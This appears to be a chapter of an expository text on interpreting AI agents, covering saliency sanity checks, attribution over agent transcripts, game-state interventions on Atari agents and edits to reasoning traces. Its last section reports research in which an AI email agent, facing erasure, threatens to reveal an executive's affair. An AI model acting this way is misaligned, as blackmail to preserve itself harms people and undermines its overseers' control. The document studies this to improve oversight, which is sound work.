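### The model-randomisation check

A saliency map can look sensible and still reveal nothing about the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the learned weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, one layer after another starting at the output, and recomputed the maps each time. This destroys what the network learned, so a map that stays the same cannot depend on it.

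Plain gradient maps changed, as they should, but maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, barely did. Adebayo and colleagues compare such methods to an edge detector, which outlines the shapes in any picture without using a trained network. Its outlines look much like the maps, and people find them plausible because the outlined object is usually what matters. In a second check, the researchers trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, and some methods again produced maps that a viewer could easily mistake for legitimate ones.

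Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, ran the first check on agents for four Atari games, using 1,000 states from each. Most of the methods they tested passed. The blur method depended only weakly on the output layer, which has the most direct effect on the choice of action. When they changed its formula to measure only the chosen action, the dependence rose sharply. This supports Puri and colleagues' complaint about scores that mix all the actions.

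*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) criticizes the check, reporting that the outcome depends on the images used and that guided backpropagation passes when the task is built so that only one of several objects determines the label. Passing is also weak evidence, because the check rules out only methods that ignore the network. When Huber and colleagues tested how well methods that passed could find influential pixels, the results depended on whether they covered pixels with black or with random noise.

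### What would the check be for a transcript?

Suppose someone reads the rebooking agent's transcript and concludes that the agent chose the 20:45 flight because of the price. If we scrambled the agent's weights and ran it again, it would write gibberish and the reader's explanation would change, so even a method that only paraphrased the transcript would pass. If we scrambled the weights but kept the old transcript, the explanation would stay the same because the reader never sees the weights, so every reader would fail.

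A more informative check is to replace the agent with one that learned something different but produced the same transcript, such as the list-order agent. An explanation based only on the transcript fails this check because it would be the same for both agents. Passing requires further evidence, such as new runs or access to the model's weights.

A method that uses a model's weights may work even when those weights come from a different model than the one that acted. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, used gradients to find which earlier steps an agent's action was based on. For runs by Qwen3.5-9B, they compared its own gradients with those of other models. Two Granite models ranked the correct source higher on average than Qwen did, although they were much less likely to take the same actions. Scores like these locate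 information in the record, and Liu and colleagues say that they do not trace the acting model's internal computation. The acting model's own gradients could still contain extra information that this test would miss. GPT-5.6 and human reviewers decided the correct sources by reading the transcripts, so a method that detected a hidden habit of the acting model would not have scored higher for it.

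### Token and context attribution

For language models, researchers usually call saliency *attribution*. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, treat a part of the input as influential if removing it makes the model less likely to write what it wrote. For an output Y, an input X and a part s, the basic score is

score(s) = log p(Y | X) − log p(Y | X without s)

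If a model writes a given tool call with probability 0.8 when a passage is present and 0.1 when it is missing, the passage's score is the log of the ratio, log 8, or about 2.1. The scored parts of the input may be tokens or sentences. *Context attribution* scores the documents or messages supplied to the model, and *thought attribution* scores the sentences of its reasoning trace.

Removing each part in turn takes one run of the model per part. It also misses duplicated information, because if two messages both state the price limit, removing either one may change nothing. Researchers can address this by removing many random sets of parts and fitting a linear model to the results, but this takes even more runs. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) reports that established methods such as Shapley values, which average a part's effect over many combinations of the others, are slow or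 inaccurate on long inputs. Gradients approximate all the effects at once but take considerable memory. Attention weights require no extra computation because the model already produces them when it runs, but averaging them gives unreliable scores. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore use removal experiments to learn how much each attention head (one of the many units that compute these weights) should count, then apply the result to new text with little computation.

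The same idea can be used to test an attribution, by removing the k highest-scoring parts together and measuring how far the log-probability of the output falls. If it hardly falls, the scores were wrong. But the test shares a weakness with the classical methods. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), who tested claims about Atari agents by changing the game itself, point out in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* that blurring and masking produce images that could never appear in the game, so the network's response to them may not mean much. Similarly, removing the result of a tool call leaves a transcript unlike anything an agent normally reads.

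### Attribution over whole runs

Agents' inputs have an order, and Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, make use of it. They reveal the history to the model one component at a time and give each component the gain it brings:

gain(i) = log p(action | components 1 to i) − log p(action | components 1 to i − 1)

In one example, a customer asks about a delayed delivery and the agent issues a refund that nobody requested. The method attributes the refund to a stored memory that refunds had earned high ratings. The evidence consists of eight runs that the researchers constructed, so it illustrates the method more than it tests it.

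Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, tested the incremental method and simple removal on 1,349 runs. In each run, annotators had labelled one earlier component as the main cause of an action or refusal. Removal ranked that component first in 53.7% of runs, and the incremental method did so in 36.9%. Both did worse when other components came between the cause and the action:

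| What the agent did | Removal: cause directly before | Removal: cause further back | Incremental: cause directly before | Incremental: cause further back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe action | 85.2% | 36.8% | 41.3% | 30.1% |
| Safety refusal | 94.6% | 44.6% | 18.0% | 12.7% |
| Action the user wanted | 100% | 12.0% | 100% | 46.9% |

The perfect scores mean little, because those runs had only two components to choose from. The score falls to 12.0% in cases where the cause is typically the user's original request. By the time the agent acts, its later steps probably contain enough of that request that removing the original message makes little difference.

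These rates measure agreement with labels that a language model helped write from the transcripts. If an agent acted for a reason that did not appear in its transcript, a faithful attribution could count as an error. The study is therefore better evidence about tracing visible information than about faithfulness.

### The rebooking agent

Just before the rebooking agent calls `update_reservation_flights`, its input contains the airline's rules, the customer's request, the reservation, the search results, its own reasoning, its proposal and the customer's "yes". The call is a string with several parts: the tool name depends on the rules and the "yes", the flight number comes from the search results, and the reservation number comes from another part of the input. A single score for the whole call adds these together, so a map might highlight the source of a long reservation number and show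 little about what influenced the choice of flight.

Liu and colleagues deal with this by attaching a question to each attribution. They compare the recorded action with an alternative that lacks what the question asks about, such as the same action without a commitment to that reservation number. They then compute the gradient of the difference between the two. Like SARFA, this is meant to exclude influences on everything else. They tested the method on 1,041 questions about runs by GPT-4.1, using three small models and a fourth to settle disagreements.

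| Question | Correct source found |
|---|---|
| What led to this unsafe action? | 94.8% |
| Which rule governed this action? | 85.9% |
| Which earlier failure led to this? | 41.6% |
| Where did this value come from? | 36.5% |

The last result is disappointing because that question seems the most mechanical. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 67.7% just by reading the run. In nearly three quarters of the errors, the method picked a later mention of the right information. In one run, a tool result supplied a ZIP code at step 12, the agent reused it at step 17, and the method chose step 17. That answer might be enough for someone who only wants to know what the call relied on, but not for someone tracing where a wrong ZIP code came from.

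The agent's own text causes a more serious problem. Suppose again that 80% of its traces settle on the 20:45 flight, and that it proposes this flight 95% of the time after such a trace and 20% of the time otherwise. Once the trace contains "The 20:45 costs $60 more, so it fits", deleting the customer's $100 limit may leave the probability of the proposal at 95%, which gives the limit a score of zero. Now suppose that the limit is missing from the start and only 40% of traces settle on that flight. The probability of the proposal then falls from 80% to 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 50%. Deleting the limit after the trace is written misses this effect because the limit affects the proposal only through the trace.

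Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026), in *Tokengeist*, call this *provenance collapse*. In their example, an airline agent tells a customer that her insurance will provide a full refund. Ordinary attribution selects the preceding tool result, which confirms the cancellation but never mentions insurance. To fix this, they repeat the attribution, finding the turns the statement depends on, then the turns those depend on, until they reach something the user wrote. This leads back to the customer's health reason for cancelling and, through the insurance field in an earlier lookup, to the user ID she gave at the start.

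On 3,970 passages from 685 conversations, repeating the attribution raised the share of original sources found from 11–38% to 82–94%, depending on the model. Part of this gain follows from the test's design, because the correct answers were chains leading back to original sources, which a single pass does not try to build. The method can also drift, because after the first step it attributes the whole of each earlier turn, including sentences unrelated to the statement being examined.

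With these precautions, saliency can still show which search result supplied the rebooking agent's flight number, whether the customer's "yes" affected the call, and whether a stray instruction in a tool result did. Developers often need this information when they investigate a wrong booking.

A saliency map is much less helpful for explaining why the agent chose its plan. Suppose the agent searched only for direct flights because training had made that a habit. Deleting any one message would leave the habit in place, so no message would score highly. The map divides credit only among parts of the input, so it can't credit what is in the weights. It also doesn't show how the agent combined those parts. The agent may have compared the fare with the limit, but high scores for both don't show that it did.

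A map scored by turns would also fail to distinguish the list-order agent from the price-checking agent, because it would highlight the search results for both. A finer map might show that only the price-checking agent is sensitive to the fares, but it could not score "last in the list", because that position is not a word that can be deleted.

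## Interventions on the game: testing what a saliency map seems to show

A saliency map shows which parts of the screen an agent is sensitive to, and people infer the rest of the explanation. In the Atari game Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. A good way to score is to open a gap in the wall, called a tunnel, and send the ball through to the top rows. Maps of trained agents often highlight the area around the tunnel, which people may take to mean that the agents aim at it. Atrey and colleagues looked at how often researchers test such conclusions, then tested three themselves.

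### Forty-six claims, three tests

Of 90 papers surveyed, 11 used saliency maps to make a total of 46 claims about agents' behaviour. Every claim relied on the assumption that the agent was focusing on the salient regions. Forty also explained the behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Nobody had tested any of the 30 claims based on gradient or attention maps.

Some of the claims would be hard to test. Yang and colleagues wrote that an agent in the racing game Enduro "celebrates in advance", because its saliency map shifted from the cars to the mileage board when it had 13 cars left to pass. Another claim was that an agent in Seaquest, a submarine game, noticed a diver but misunderstood it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues object that no obvious experiment could disprove such a "misunderstanding". Other claims were testable. For example, Greydanus and colleagues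 suggested that their Pong agent had learned a precise series of moves that beat one particular opponent. Playing the agent against a different opponent would have tested this, but the survey lists no experiment for it.

The three tested claims all described weaknesses, and the tests supported all three. Annasamy and Sycara suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they put an extra pellet next to the route, and the agent left it uneaten. When they turned a formation of Space Invaders ships upside down, the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear them. Rupprecht and colleagues suspected that a Seaquest agent had not learned to surface for air, and when they watched it play, it mostly died of suffocation. The survey is therefore evidence that researchers rarely tested their interpretations of saliency maps, but the other 43 claims could still be true.

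### A template for claims that could be false

Atrey and colleagues recommend writing every such claim in one form:

{concept} is salient ⇒ the agent has learned {representation}, resulting in {behaviour}

The claim about Breakout is then that if the bricks are salient, the agent has learned to identify a partly complete tunnel and so moves the paddle to hit the ball towards it.

This makes the claim easier to test because it separates what the map shows from what a person infers. An agent's network stays fixed once training ends, so if it has learned to recognise tunnels in general, a tunnel elsewhere on the screen should be salient too. If the saliency does not follow the tunnel, that is evidence against the claim.

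### Three kinds of intervention

Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change a researcher can make to run such a test. A game's *state* here means the hidden variables it uses to draw the screen, such as the score and the positions of objects.

| Intervention | Pixels | Game state | Concept in the claim | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Change | Stays the same | Stays the same | Adding noise too faint for people to see |
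| Semantics-preserving | Change | Changes | Stays the same | Mirroring the scene |
| Fat-hand | Change | Changes | Changes too | Teleporting the player |

The term "fat-hand" comes from the causal modelling literature. It describes an intervention that also unintentionally changes other relevant things, like a finger that presses two keys at once. How an intervention is classified depends on the claim being tested. For example, moving an enemy preserves the concept "enemy" but changes the concept "enemy close to the player".

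The blurring and masking used to make saliency maps mostly distort the screen, so they can produce images the game could never show. Atrey and colleagues therefore changed the game's state and let the game draw the new screen. They used Toybox, a re-implementation of Atari games that lets researchers set the hidden variables. They trained agents on Breakout and on Amidar, a maze game, with A2C, a standard algorithm, and computed gradient, blur and object-masking maps for the altered states.

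### Moving the tunnel

The first case study shifted the bricks sideways in a Breakout frame with a salient tunnel. The shift left the tunnel intact, so its saliency should have stayed about the same. Instead it weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right. Because the paddle was on the right, the study also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original pattern did not return. Mirroring the bricks, with or without the ball and paddle, did not preserve the pattern either.

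The saliency thus depended heavily on where the tunnel was, which is good evidence against the claim that the agent recognises tunnels wherever they are. But the researchers compared only the maps and did not measure where the agent sent the ball. An agent that always opens its tunnel on the same side might well have learned to aim there.

### Changing the score

In Amidar, the player has to travel along every line of a grid while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure, which is surprising because people don't need the score to play. The agent may have used the score to keep its place in a memorised route, since the game is deterministic and the same route always produces the same scores.

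Atrey and colleagues altered the display in four ways and recorded the first 1,000 steps of play, averaging over 50 samples. They measured how much the reward and the saliency of the score differed from their values in the normal game, and correlated the two differences. The table gives the correlations for object-masking maps.

| Change to the displayed score | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 |
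| Replaced by a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 |
| Fixed at one number from 0 to 200 | 0.041 |
| Started at 3,000 and reduced by 1 to 20 at every step | 0.119 |

All four changes affected the agent's reward, usually because it died early, and the resets and random numbers were especially harmful. Yet the score's saliency followed almost the same course as in the normal game. The correlations were also weak for blur maps (−0.10 to −0.02) and gradient maps (0.26 to 0.29).

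The study's main text calls all but one of the correlations in the table statistically insignificant, but its appendix gives very small p-values for three of the four. I would give little weight to either statement, because the p-values are calculated as if the 1,000 measurements were independent, and successive moments of a game are not. The size of the correlations is more informative. Even a correlation of 0.274 means that differences in saliency account for only about 7.5% of the variation in the differences in reward.

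The saliency map correctly suggested that the score mattered to the agent. It was much less useful for working out how the agent used the score, or for telling when a change to the score had ruined the agent's play.

### Moving the enemies

In Amidar, enemies near the player seemed to be more salient, which suggested that the agent had learned to identify and avoid nearby enemies. Atrey and colleagues first recorded enemies' distance from the player and their saliency over 1,000 frames of ordinary play. They then moved salient enemies closer to the player or further away. A negative correlation between distance and saliency means that closer enemies were more salient.

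| Enemy | Object masking: ordinary play | Object masking: enemies moved | Blur: ordinary play | Blur: enemies moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.20 | −0.13 |
| 2 | −0.30 | 0.04 | −0.19 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.12 | −0.02 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| 4 | −0.28 | −0.03 | −0.32 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.05 | −0.06 | −0.22 | 0.03 |

(The −0.30 for enemy 2 is probably a misprint for −0.03, which would fit its reported p-value of 0.35.)

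The researchers conclude that distance and saliency were not correlated even in ordinary play. That is too strong for the blur maps, in which closer enemies were somewhat more salient. The observers had probably noticed a real pattern, but most of it disappeared when the researchers moved the enemies, so distance was probably not its main cause. Distance may still have had a small effect, because a weak correlation of −0.13 remained in the blur maps for Enemy 1, which had the most data because it was salient most often.

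### Three lessons

*A saliency map suggests hypotheses but does not confirm them.* Atrey and colleagues call maps an exploratory tool, not an explanatory one. A later finding about Pong illustrates this more clearly than their own example. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found that maps of trained agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, which a sensible player would watch. But they had also built an agent whose policy was a readable decision tree, and this agent largely ignored the ball and compared its paddle's height with its opponent's.

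An agent can infer the ball's height from the opponent's paddle because the game makes the opponent follow the ball, and the two heights have a correlation of 99.6%. When Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but let it play on, the ordinary neural-network agents fell to the level of random play. The saliency maps correctly highlighted the opponent's paddle, but it was a mistake to assume that the agents used it as a person would.

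*An intervention should produce an input that the agent could encounter.* Otherwise, it may show only how the network responds to nonsense. Changing the game's state avoids impossible images, but it can still create situations that never arise in play. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) distinguish between states an agent reaches by following its policy, states it could reach only by acting differently, and valid states it could never reach from the start. They created an unreachable state by filling in one line of the Amidar grid before the game began. This left the agent with slightly less to do, yet its reward fell by an order of magnitude.

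A score that counts down from 3,000 also never occurs in ordinary play. The agent may have played badly because it relied on the score in the way the hypothesis describes, or because the number was unfamiliar. A useful control would be another change that is equally unfamiliar but should do no harm if the hypothesis is true.

A related problem is that an agent may do worse only because the altered game is harder. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) therefore concentrates on changes that make games easier, such as stopping all the cars in Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road. About 130 people each practised one of 15 games, then played the original and an altered version. On average, people did better in the altered version in 13 of the 15 games. Most agents did much worse in the altered games, and even IMPALA,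 the most robust of the standard neural-network agents, lost more than half its performance in 10 of them. Difficulty can't explain most of these failures, but unfamiliarity still could, because an agent trained on moving traffic has never seen a road full of stationary cars.

In Amidar, the saliency of the score stayed nearly the same while the agent went from playing well to dying early. Someone monitoring an agent should therefore not take an unchanged explanation as evidence that its behaviour has not changed.

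### Limits and later replies

Atrey and colleagues tested two games and one network design, and called their choice of model arbitrary because they were studying explanation methods. But the training algorithm can make a large difference to saliency maps. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) added up the saliency of each object in Breakout. Bricks received about 60% of the total in agents trained with DQN or QR-DQN, but only about 20% in agents trained with A2C or PPO. Findings about an A2C agent's maps may therefore not hold for a DQN agent's.

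Beylier and colleagues also give the best evidence in favour of saliency maps. They changed the colour of the bricks and measured the relative change in reward:

Δr = (reward after the change − normal reward) / normal reward

For the DQN and QR-DQN agents, Δr approached −1, so they lost nearly all their reward. For the A2C and PPO agents, it stayed near 0. As a control, the researchers recoloured the score display and the wall, which changed a similar number of pixels but had no measurable effect on any agent. Saliency thus correctly indicated which agents would fail. Three other saliency methods also showed that the DQN and QR-DQN agents relied heavily on the bricks.

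This is only a partial reply, because Beylier and colleagues agree that saliency has to be combined with tests of behaviour. Their method also needs a list of objects in advance, and they warn that it may miss relations such as distance. Aiming at a tunnel and avoiding a nearby enemy both involve such relations.

Huber and colleagues object that the original case studies relied on people inspecting maps, both to form the hypotheses and to test them. This criticism fits the tunnel study better than the two Amidar studies, which measured average saliency inside fixed boxes. Huber and colleagues instead compute a score by covering the whole screen, uncovering 84 pixels at a time in the order given by the map, and measuring how quickly the agent's output for its original action recovers. None of the five methods they tested was best throughout. When they covered the screen with random noise and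 measured the action's advantage, randomly generated maps scored slightly higher than all five methods on two of the four games. The score removes the subjective judgement, but partly uncovered screens bring back the problem of unrealistic inputs.

No trained game agent's true reasons are fully known yet, so no benchmark can simply compare a saliency map with the right answer. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) take a step towards such a benchmark in *A Differentiable Atari VCS* by rebuilding the Atari console as software that gradient methods can analyse. Their versions match a reference emulator exactly on all 64 supported games. Because they know every operation in the machine, they can check an explanation of how, say, a joystick movement affects the screen. So far they have shown only that such tests are feasible, and a method that explains a console correctly might still fail on a trained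 network.

Memory is a limit that matters more for language-model agents. Atrey and colleagues studied agents that had no memory, and they warn that repeated interventions would not work well on agents that can remember earlier ones. A language-model agent keeps the earlier part of its run in its input. If a developer changed a fare halfway through, the agent might see two contradictory search results, and its confused response would be weak evidence of how it normally chooses a flight.

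### The template applied to a language-model agent

Someone who reads the rebooking agent's transcript might say that it chose the 20:45 flight because it was keeping to the customer's budget. In the template, with a mention in the trace taking the place of saliency, this becomes:

{the $100 limit} appears in the trace ⇒ the agent has learned to {compare each fare with the limit}, resulting in {proposing a flight within the limit}

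The state is now the airline's database and the customer's situation. A developer can change these before the run and let the tools return results as usual, so the agent reads only normal messages and search results. The list-order agent, which always takes the last flight in the results, shows which changes would be informative.

| Change before the run | Price-checking agent proposes | List-order agent proposes |
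|---|---|---|
| None | 20:45 | 20:45 |
| Raise the limit and both extra charges by $50 | 20:45 | 20:45 |
| Exchange the two fares, keeping the order | 18:10 | 20:45 |
| Reverse the order, keeping the fares | 20:45 | 18:10 |

Raising all the amounts by $50 preserves the relation between the fares and the limit, but it is a weak test because both agents pass. Exchanging the fares distinguishes the two agents. A fat-hand version would replace the cheaper flight with one on Friday. This changes both the date and the price, so if the agent rejected the flight, the developer would not know which change was responsible. Replacing "$100" with random characters would be a distortion, and the agent might reasonably ask the customer what she meant. The developer also needs to run each version many times, since an agent may act differently each time.

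These tests could show that the agent's choice depends on how the fares compare with the limit. But the agent writes a new trace in every run, so a researcher would have to intervene on the trace itself to find out whether its sentence about the limit contributes to that choice.

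## Interventions on a reasoning trace: edits, resampling and error correction

The rebooking agent wrote "The 18:10 is over her limit. The 20:45 costs $60 more, so it fits" and then proposed the later flight. A researcher who wants to know whether those sentences influenced the proposal can change them and see what the agent does next:

1. Record a run, including its reasoning trace and its outcome.
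2. Choose one step of the trace, usually a sentence, and keep everything before it.
3. Delete the step, reword it, put a mistake in it or replace it.
4. Let the model continue from there, or make it answer at once.
5. Repeat this many times and compare the outcomes with those of the unedited trace.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, worked out the versions that most later studies build on. They gave a model with 175 billion parameters questions from eight multiple-choice tests, sampled 100 traces per question and intervened in four ways:

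- *Early answering*: cut the trace after each sentence in turn and ask for the answer immediately.
- *Adding mistakes*: have another model write a wrong version of one sentence, then let the first model write the rest of the trace afresh.
- *Paraphrasing*: reword the beginning of the trace, in case the exact wording carries hidden information.
- *Filler tokens*: replace the whole trace with rows of dots, in case the model only benefits from the extra computation.

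In one question, 30% of an invented people called Huhulians own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. In its original trace, the model multiplied the two figures and correctly got 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the trace, the model continued from the mistake and got 6%. That was not among the answer options, so it picked 4.67%.

Lanham and colleagues plotted how often the answer stayed the same against the point at which they intervened, and measured the area above the curve. A score of 0 means that the answer never changed, and a score near 1 means that it nearly always did. These are four of the eight tests:

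| Test | Early answering | Adding mistakes | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The trace affected the answer most in algebra and least in school science, where the model hardly needed it. In logic, it affected many answers without making them more accurate. Filler tokens did not improve accuracy, and paraphrasing the trace barely changed it. On seven of the eight tests, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than a 175-billion-parameter model did, probably because the larger model could answer more of the questions without reasoning.

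In all eight tests, mistakes changed more answers than cuts did, which suggests that this model usually followed a mistake once it was in the trace. Part of the difference may be chance, because a model that regenerates the rest of a trace will sometimes reach a different answer even without an edit. Researchers can measure this effect by sampling new continuations of the unedited trace.

### What an unchanged answer can mean

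If the answer stays the same after someone corrupts a step, the model may not have used its trace. It may also have used the trace and corrected the error, in which case the trace mattered a good deal. Or the other steps may have contained enough information to reach the answer.

The correction is not always visible. Barez and colleagues describe a trace in which a model calculates the hypotenuse of a triangle as 16 when it should be 13, and later adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other sides without comment. Natural mistakes are often harmless too. In *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark that checks each step of a model's reasoning against a supplied text, 49.5% of the traces with at least one unsupported step still reached the right answer. In some of these traces the model had relied on facts learned in training, and in others it had corrected its mistake.

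A changed answer can also mislead, because almost any insertion may disturb the model. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) stopped agents at 240 points in their reasoning, added one sentence and made them choose an action immediately. A neutral sentence that named no action still changed the preferred action in 9.6% of cases. The effect of an edit therefore needs to be compared with the effect of a neutral insertion.

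Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, treats an unchanged answer as proof that the trace is for show. An agent built on GPT-4o answers a question, a critic model reverses the logic of its first reasoning step, and the agent continues from there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then rates the similarity S of the old and new answers from 0 to 1, and the faithfulness score is

φ = 1 − S

Khanzadeh counts a violation when the similarity S between the original final answer and the one produced after a strong edit is above a threshold. In one run, the agent had to start from the premise that humans do not cause global warming, yet its final answer had a similarity of 0.97 to the original.

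Khanzadeh's headline violation rate of 76.7% comes from 23 violations in 30 audited traces, although Khanzadeh also mentions a set of 500 queries. A sample that small is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 59% to 88%. Khanzadeh also gives rates of 92% for general knowledge, 96% for science and 20% for mathematics. These cannot all come from the same 30 traces, because a rate of 96% requires at least 23 traces and a rate of 92% requires at least 12 more.

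The interpretation is a bigger problem than the sample. Khanzadeh acknowledges that the agent often spots the contradiction in its next steps and returns to its usual answer, but still counts these runs as unfaithful. If the agent writes that the premise is false and then gives its original answer, the trace correctly shows why the answer did not change. The audit shows that many answers did not depend on the first step, which is unsurprising for well-known facts. The low rate of unfaithful runs in mathematics is consistent with this, since a model is less likely to know the result of a calculation in advance.

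Zaman and Srivastava apply the same rule when they replace each whole trace with three dots. Error correction is less of a problem here because the dots contain no mistake to correct, although the model may still redo the reasoning internally.

### How often models repair an edited trace

Current reasoning models recover from most edits, at least on problems they can already solve. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open-weight models on 1,157 problems in mathematics, science and logic. Their seven edits were adding a correct step written by another model, adding a wrong step, adding an invented mathematical fact, scattering random characters through a step, replacing a step with a Wikipedia paragraph, replacing a step with the opening of an unrelated trace, and paraphrasing everything up to the point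 of the edit.

They made each edit at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through the trace, and sampled eight continuations each time, for a total of about 2.9 million. A model counted as robust on a problem if at least five of the eight continuations reached the correct answer. Most models met this threshold nearly every time. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, was the least robust, and edits near the start of the trace reduced robustness the most.

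The text after the edit shows how the models recovered. Given a passage about American slavery in the middle of a problem about two-digit numbers, one model wrote "Wait, hold on, that's about slavery and the Civil War" and went back to the problem. A language model classified the sentences after each edit. In unedited traces, 15.3% of sentences expressed doubt about the preceding reasoning. The share rose sharply after most edits and returned to normal within about five sentences.

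Paraphrasing, by contrast, removed expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style, with doubt in only 7.6% of the sentences that followed. It also reduced accuracy more consistently than any other edit, including the deliberate mistakes. Seven of the nine models wrote shorter traces after it, while the other two more than tripled theirs. Lanham and colleagues had found that paraphrasing made little difference, but their traces averaged four sentences. Current models write much longer traces, in which a word like "wait" can start a useful check.

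Von Recum and colleagues tested whether doubt helps by adding the word "Wait" after the edit in the logic problems. Robustness rose by 20.5 percentage points when the edit was an unrelated opening placed early in the trace, but by about three points or less for the other early edits. Doubt seems to matter most when a model would otherwise continue with the wrong subject.

In a further test, one model continued another's edited trace. The 1.5-billion-parameter model was robust on 65% of problems when it continued its own traces and on 67% when it continued those of QwQ-32B, a much stronger model. QwQ-32B was robust on 97% when it continued the small model's traces. Robustness therefore depended far more on which model finished the reasoning than on which one started it. However, all nine models had solved every problem beforehand, so they could often start again. They may recover less often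 from errors in tasks at the limit of their ability.

Recovery also makes traces longer, and inserting a paragraph from Wikipedia more than tripled their average length. If the answer stays the same but the continuation becomes much longer, the model probably did not ignore the edit.

Asking a model whether it noticed an edit is less useful. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) warned four models that their traces might have been edited, and the models detected edits only slightly better than chance. Without the warning, they did no better than chance. When told that an irrelevant step had been inserted, the models found it in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases, but they almost never identified where a step had been deleted or paraphrased. A model can evidently correct a strange sentence without recognising that someone else wrote it.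 This is mildly reassuring if the worry is that models will behave differently once they detect the experiment, but the researchers could not test the leading closed models, whose developers do not let outsiders insert text into a trace.

### How a step's influence changes along the trace

One way to prevent written repairs is to make the model answer immediately after the error. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, corrupted one step, deleted all the later ones and measured the model's confidence in the right answer. Confidence here is a margin between the logits of possible next tokens:

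LD = (highest logit of a correct token − highest logit of an incorrect token) / S

S is the typical spread of the model's logits, which makes different models easier to compare. The effect of the corruption is the percentage of the margin that disappears:

NLDD = (LD of the clean trace − LD of the corrupted trace) / |LD of the clean trace| × 100

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, NLDD is 75. A negative value means the model became more confident in the right answer after the corruption.

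The tests covered three models with 6.7 to 9 billion parameters and used 100 examples from each of three tasks. On school arithmetic, the average NLDD was 96.7 for Llama-3.1-8B, 96.1 for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and 61.5 for Gemma-2-9B. On simple logical deductions, the averages were 20.6, 84.3 and −52.5, in the same order, although all three models solved at least 99% of the problems. Models can evidently differ in whether their answers on the same task depend on the trace.

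Ye and colleagues also looked for the step at which corruption did the most damage, which they call the *reasoning horizon*. They place it 70–85% of the way through a trace and suggest that developers could cut most of what follows. Their own detailed results support this poorly:

| Task | Number of steps | Llama | DeepSeek | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 8 | Step 6 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
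| Matching brackets | 12 | Step 11 | Step 11 | Step 9 |
| Logical deduction | 16 | Step 16 | Step 16 | Step 11 |

Only three of the nine horizons fall between 70% and 85%. For two models, the most influential step in the deductions was the last one, so nothing would be left to cut. In Lanham and colleagues' algebra problems, too, the answer often did not settle until the final two sentences.

The design also mixes several effects. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that corrupting a step may have little effect because the earlier steps were already sufficient. The design may also overstate the effect of an error, because the corrupted trace loses all its later steps and some of the fall in confidence may come from the missing text rather than the error. Cutting an uncorrupted trace at the same point would separate these two causes.

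### Replacing a step with the model's own words

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that a trace is only one of many a model could have written, and that researchers should study how outcomes vary across them. An edit is *on-policy* if the model could plausibly have written the new text at that point, and *off-policy* otherwise. In *on-policy resampling*, the researcher cuts the trace short, lets the model write many possible next sentences and keeps those with the desired meaning.

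The main experiments use a scenario by Lynch and colleagues. An AI agent handling a company's email reads that an executive is having an affair and will erase the agent at five o'clock. Some models respond by threatening to reveal the affair. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences into the reasoning trace that might discourage this, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. The off-policy sentences were handwritten or came from another model or from the same model in a different context. The model itself produced the on-policy sentences at that point in the trace.

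The off-policy insertions mostly changed the rate of blackmail by close to zero. The on-policy ones had larger and more consistent effects, and for some traces they eliminated blackmail altogether. The pattern was similar in a second scenario about whistleblowing, and when the researchers chose the positions at random. The text just after each insertion was less different:

| Source of the sentence | No effect on the next text | Acknowledged only | Changed the plan |
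|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 10.7% | 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 9.7% | 64.2% |
| Same model, different context | 27.6% | 10.3% | 62.0% |
| Resampled on the spot | 11.4% | 21.1% | 67.4% |

These figures are for blackmail. Off-policy sentences often changed the plan briefly but had little effect on the outcome, which suggests that the models later returned to their original plan.

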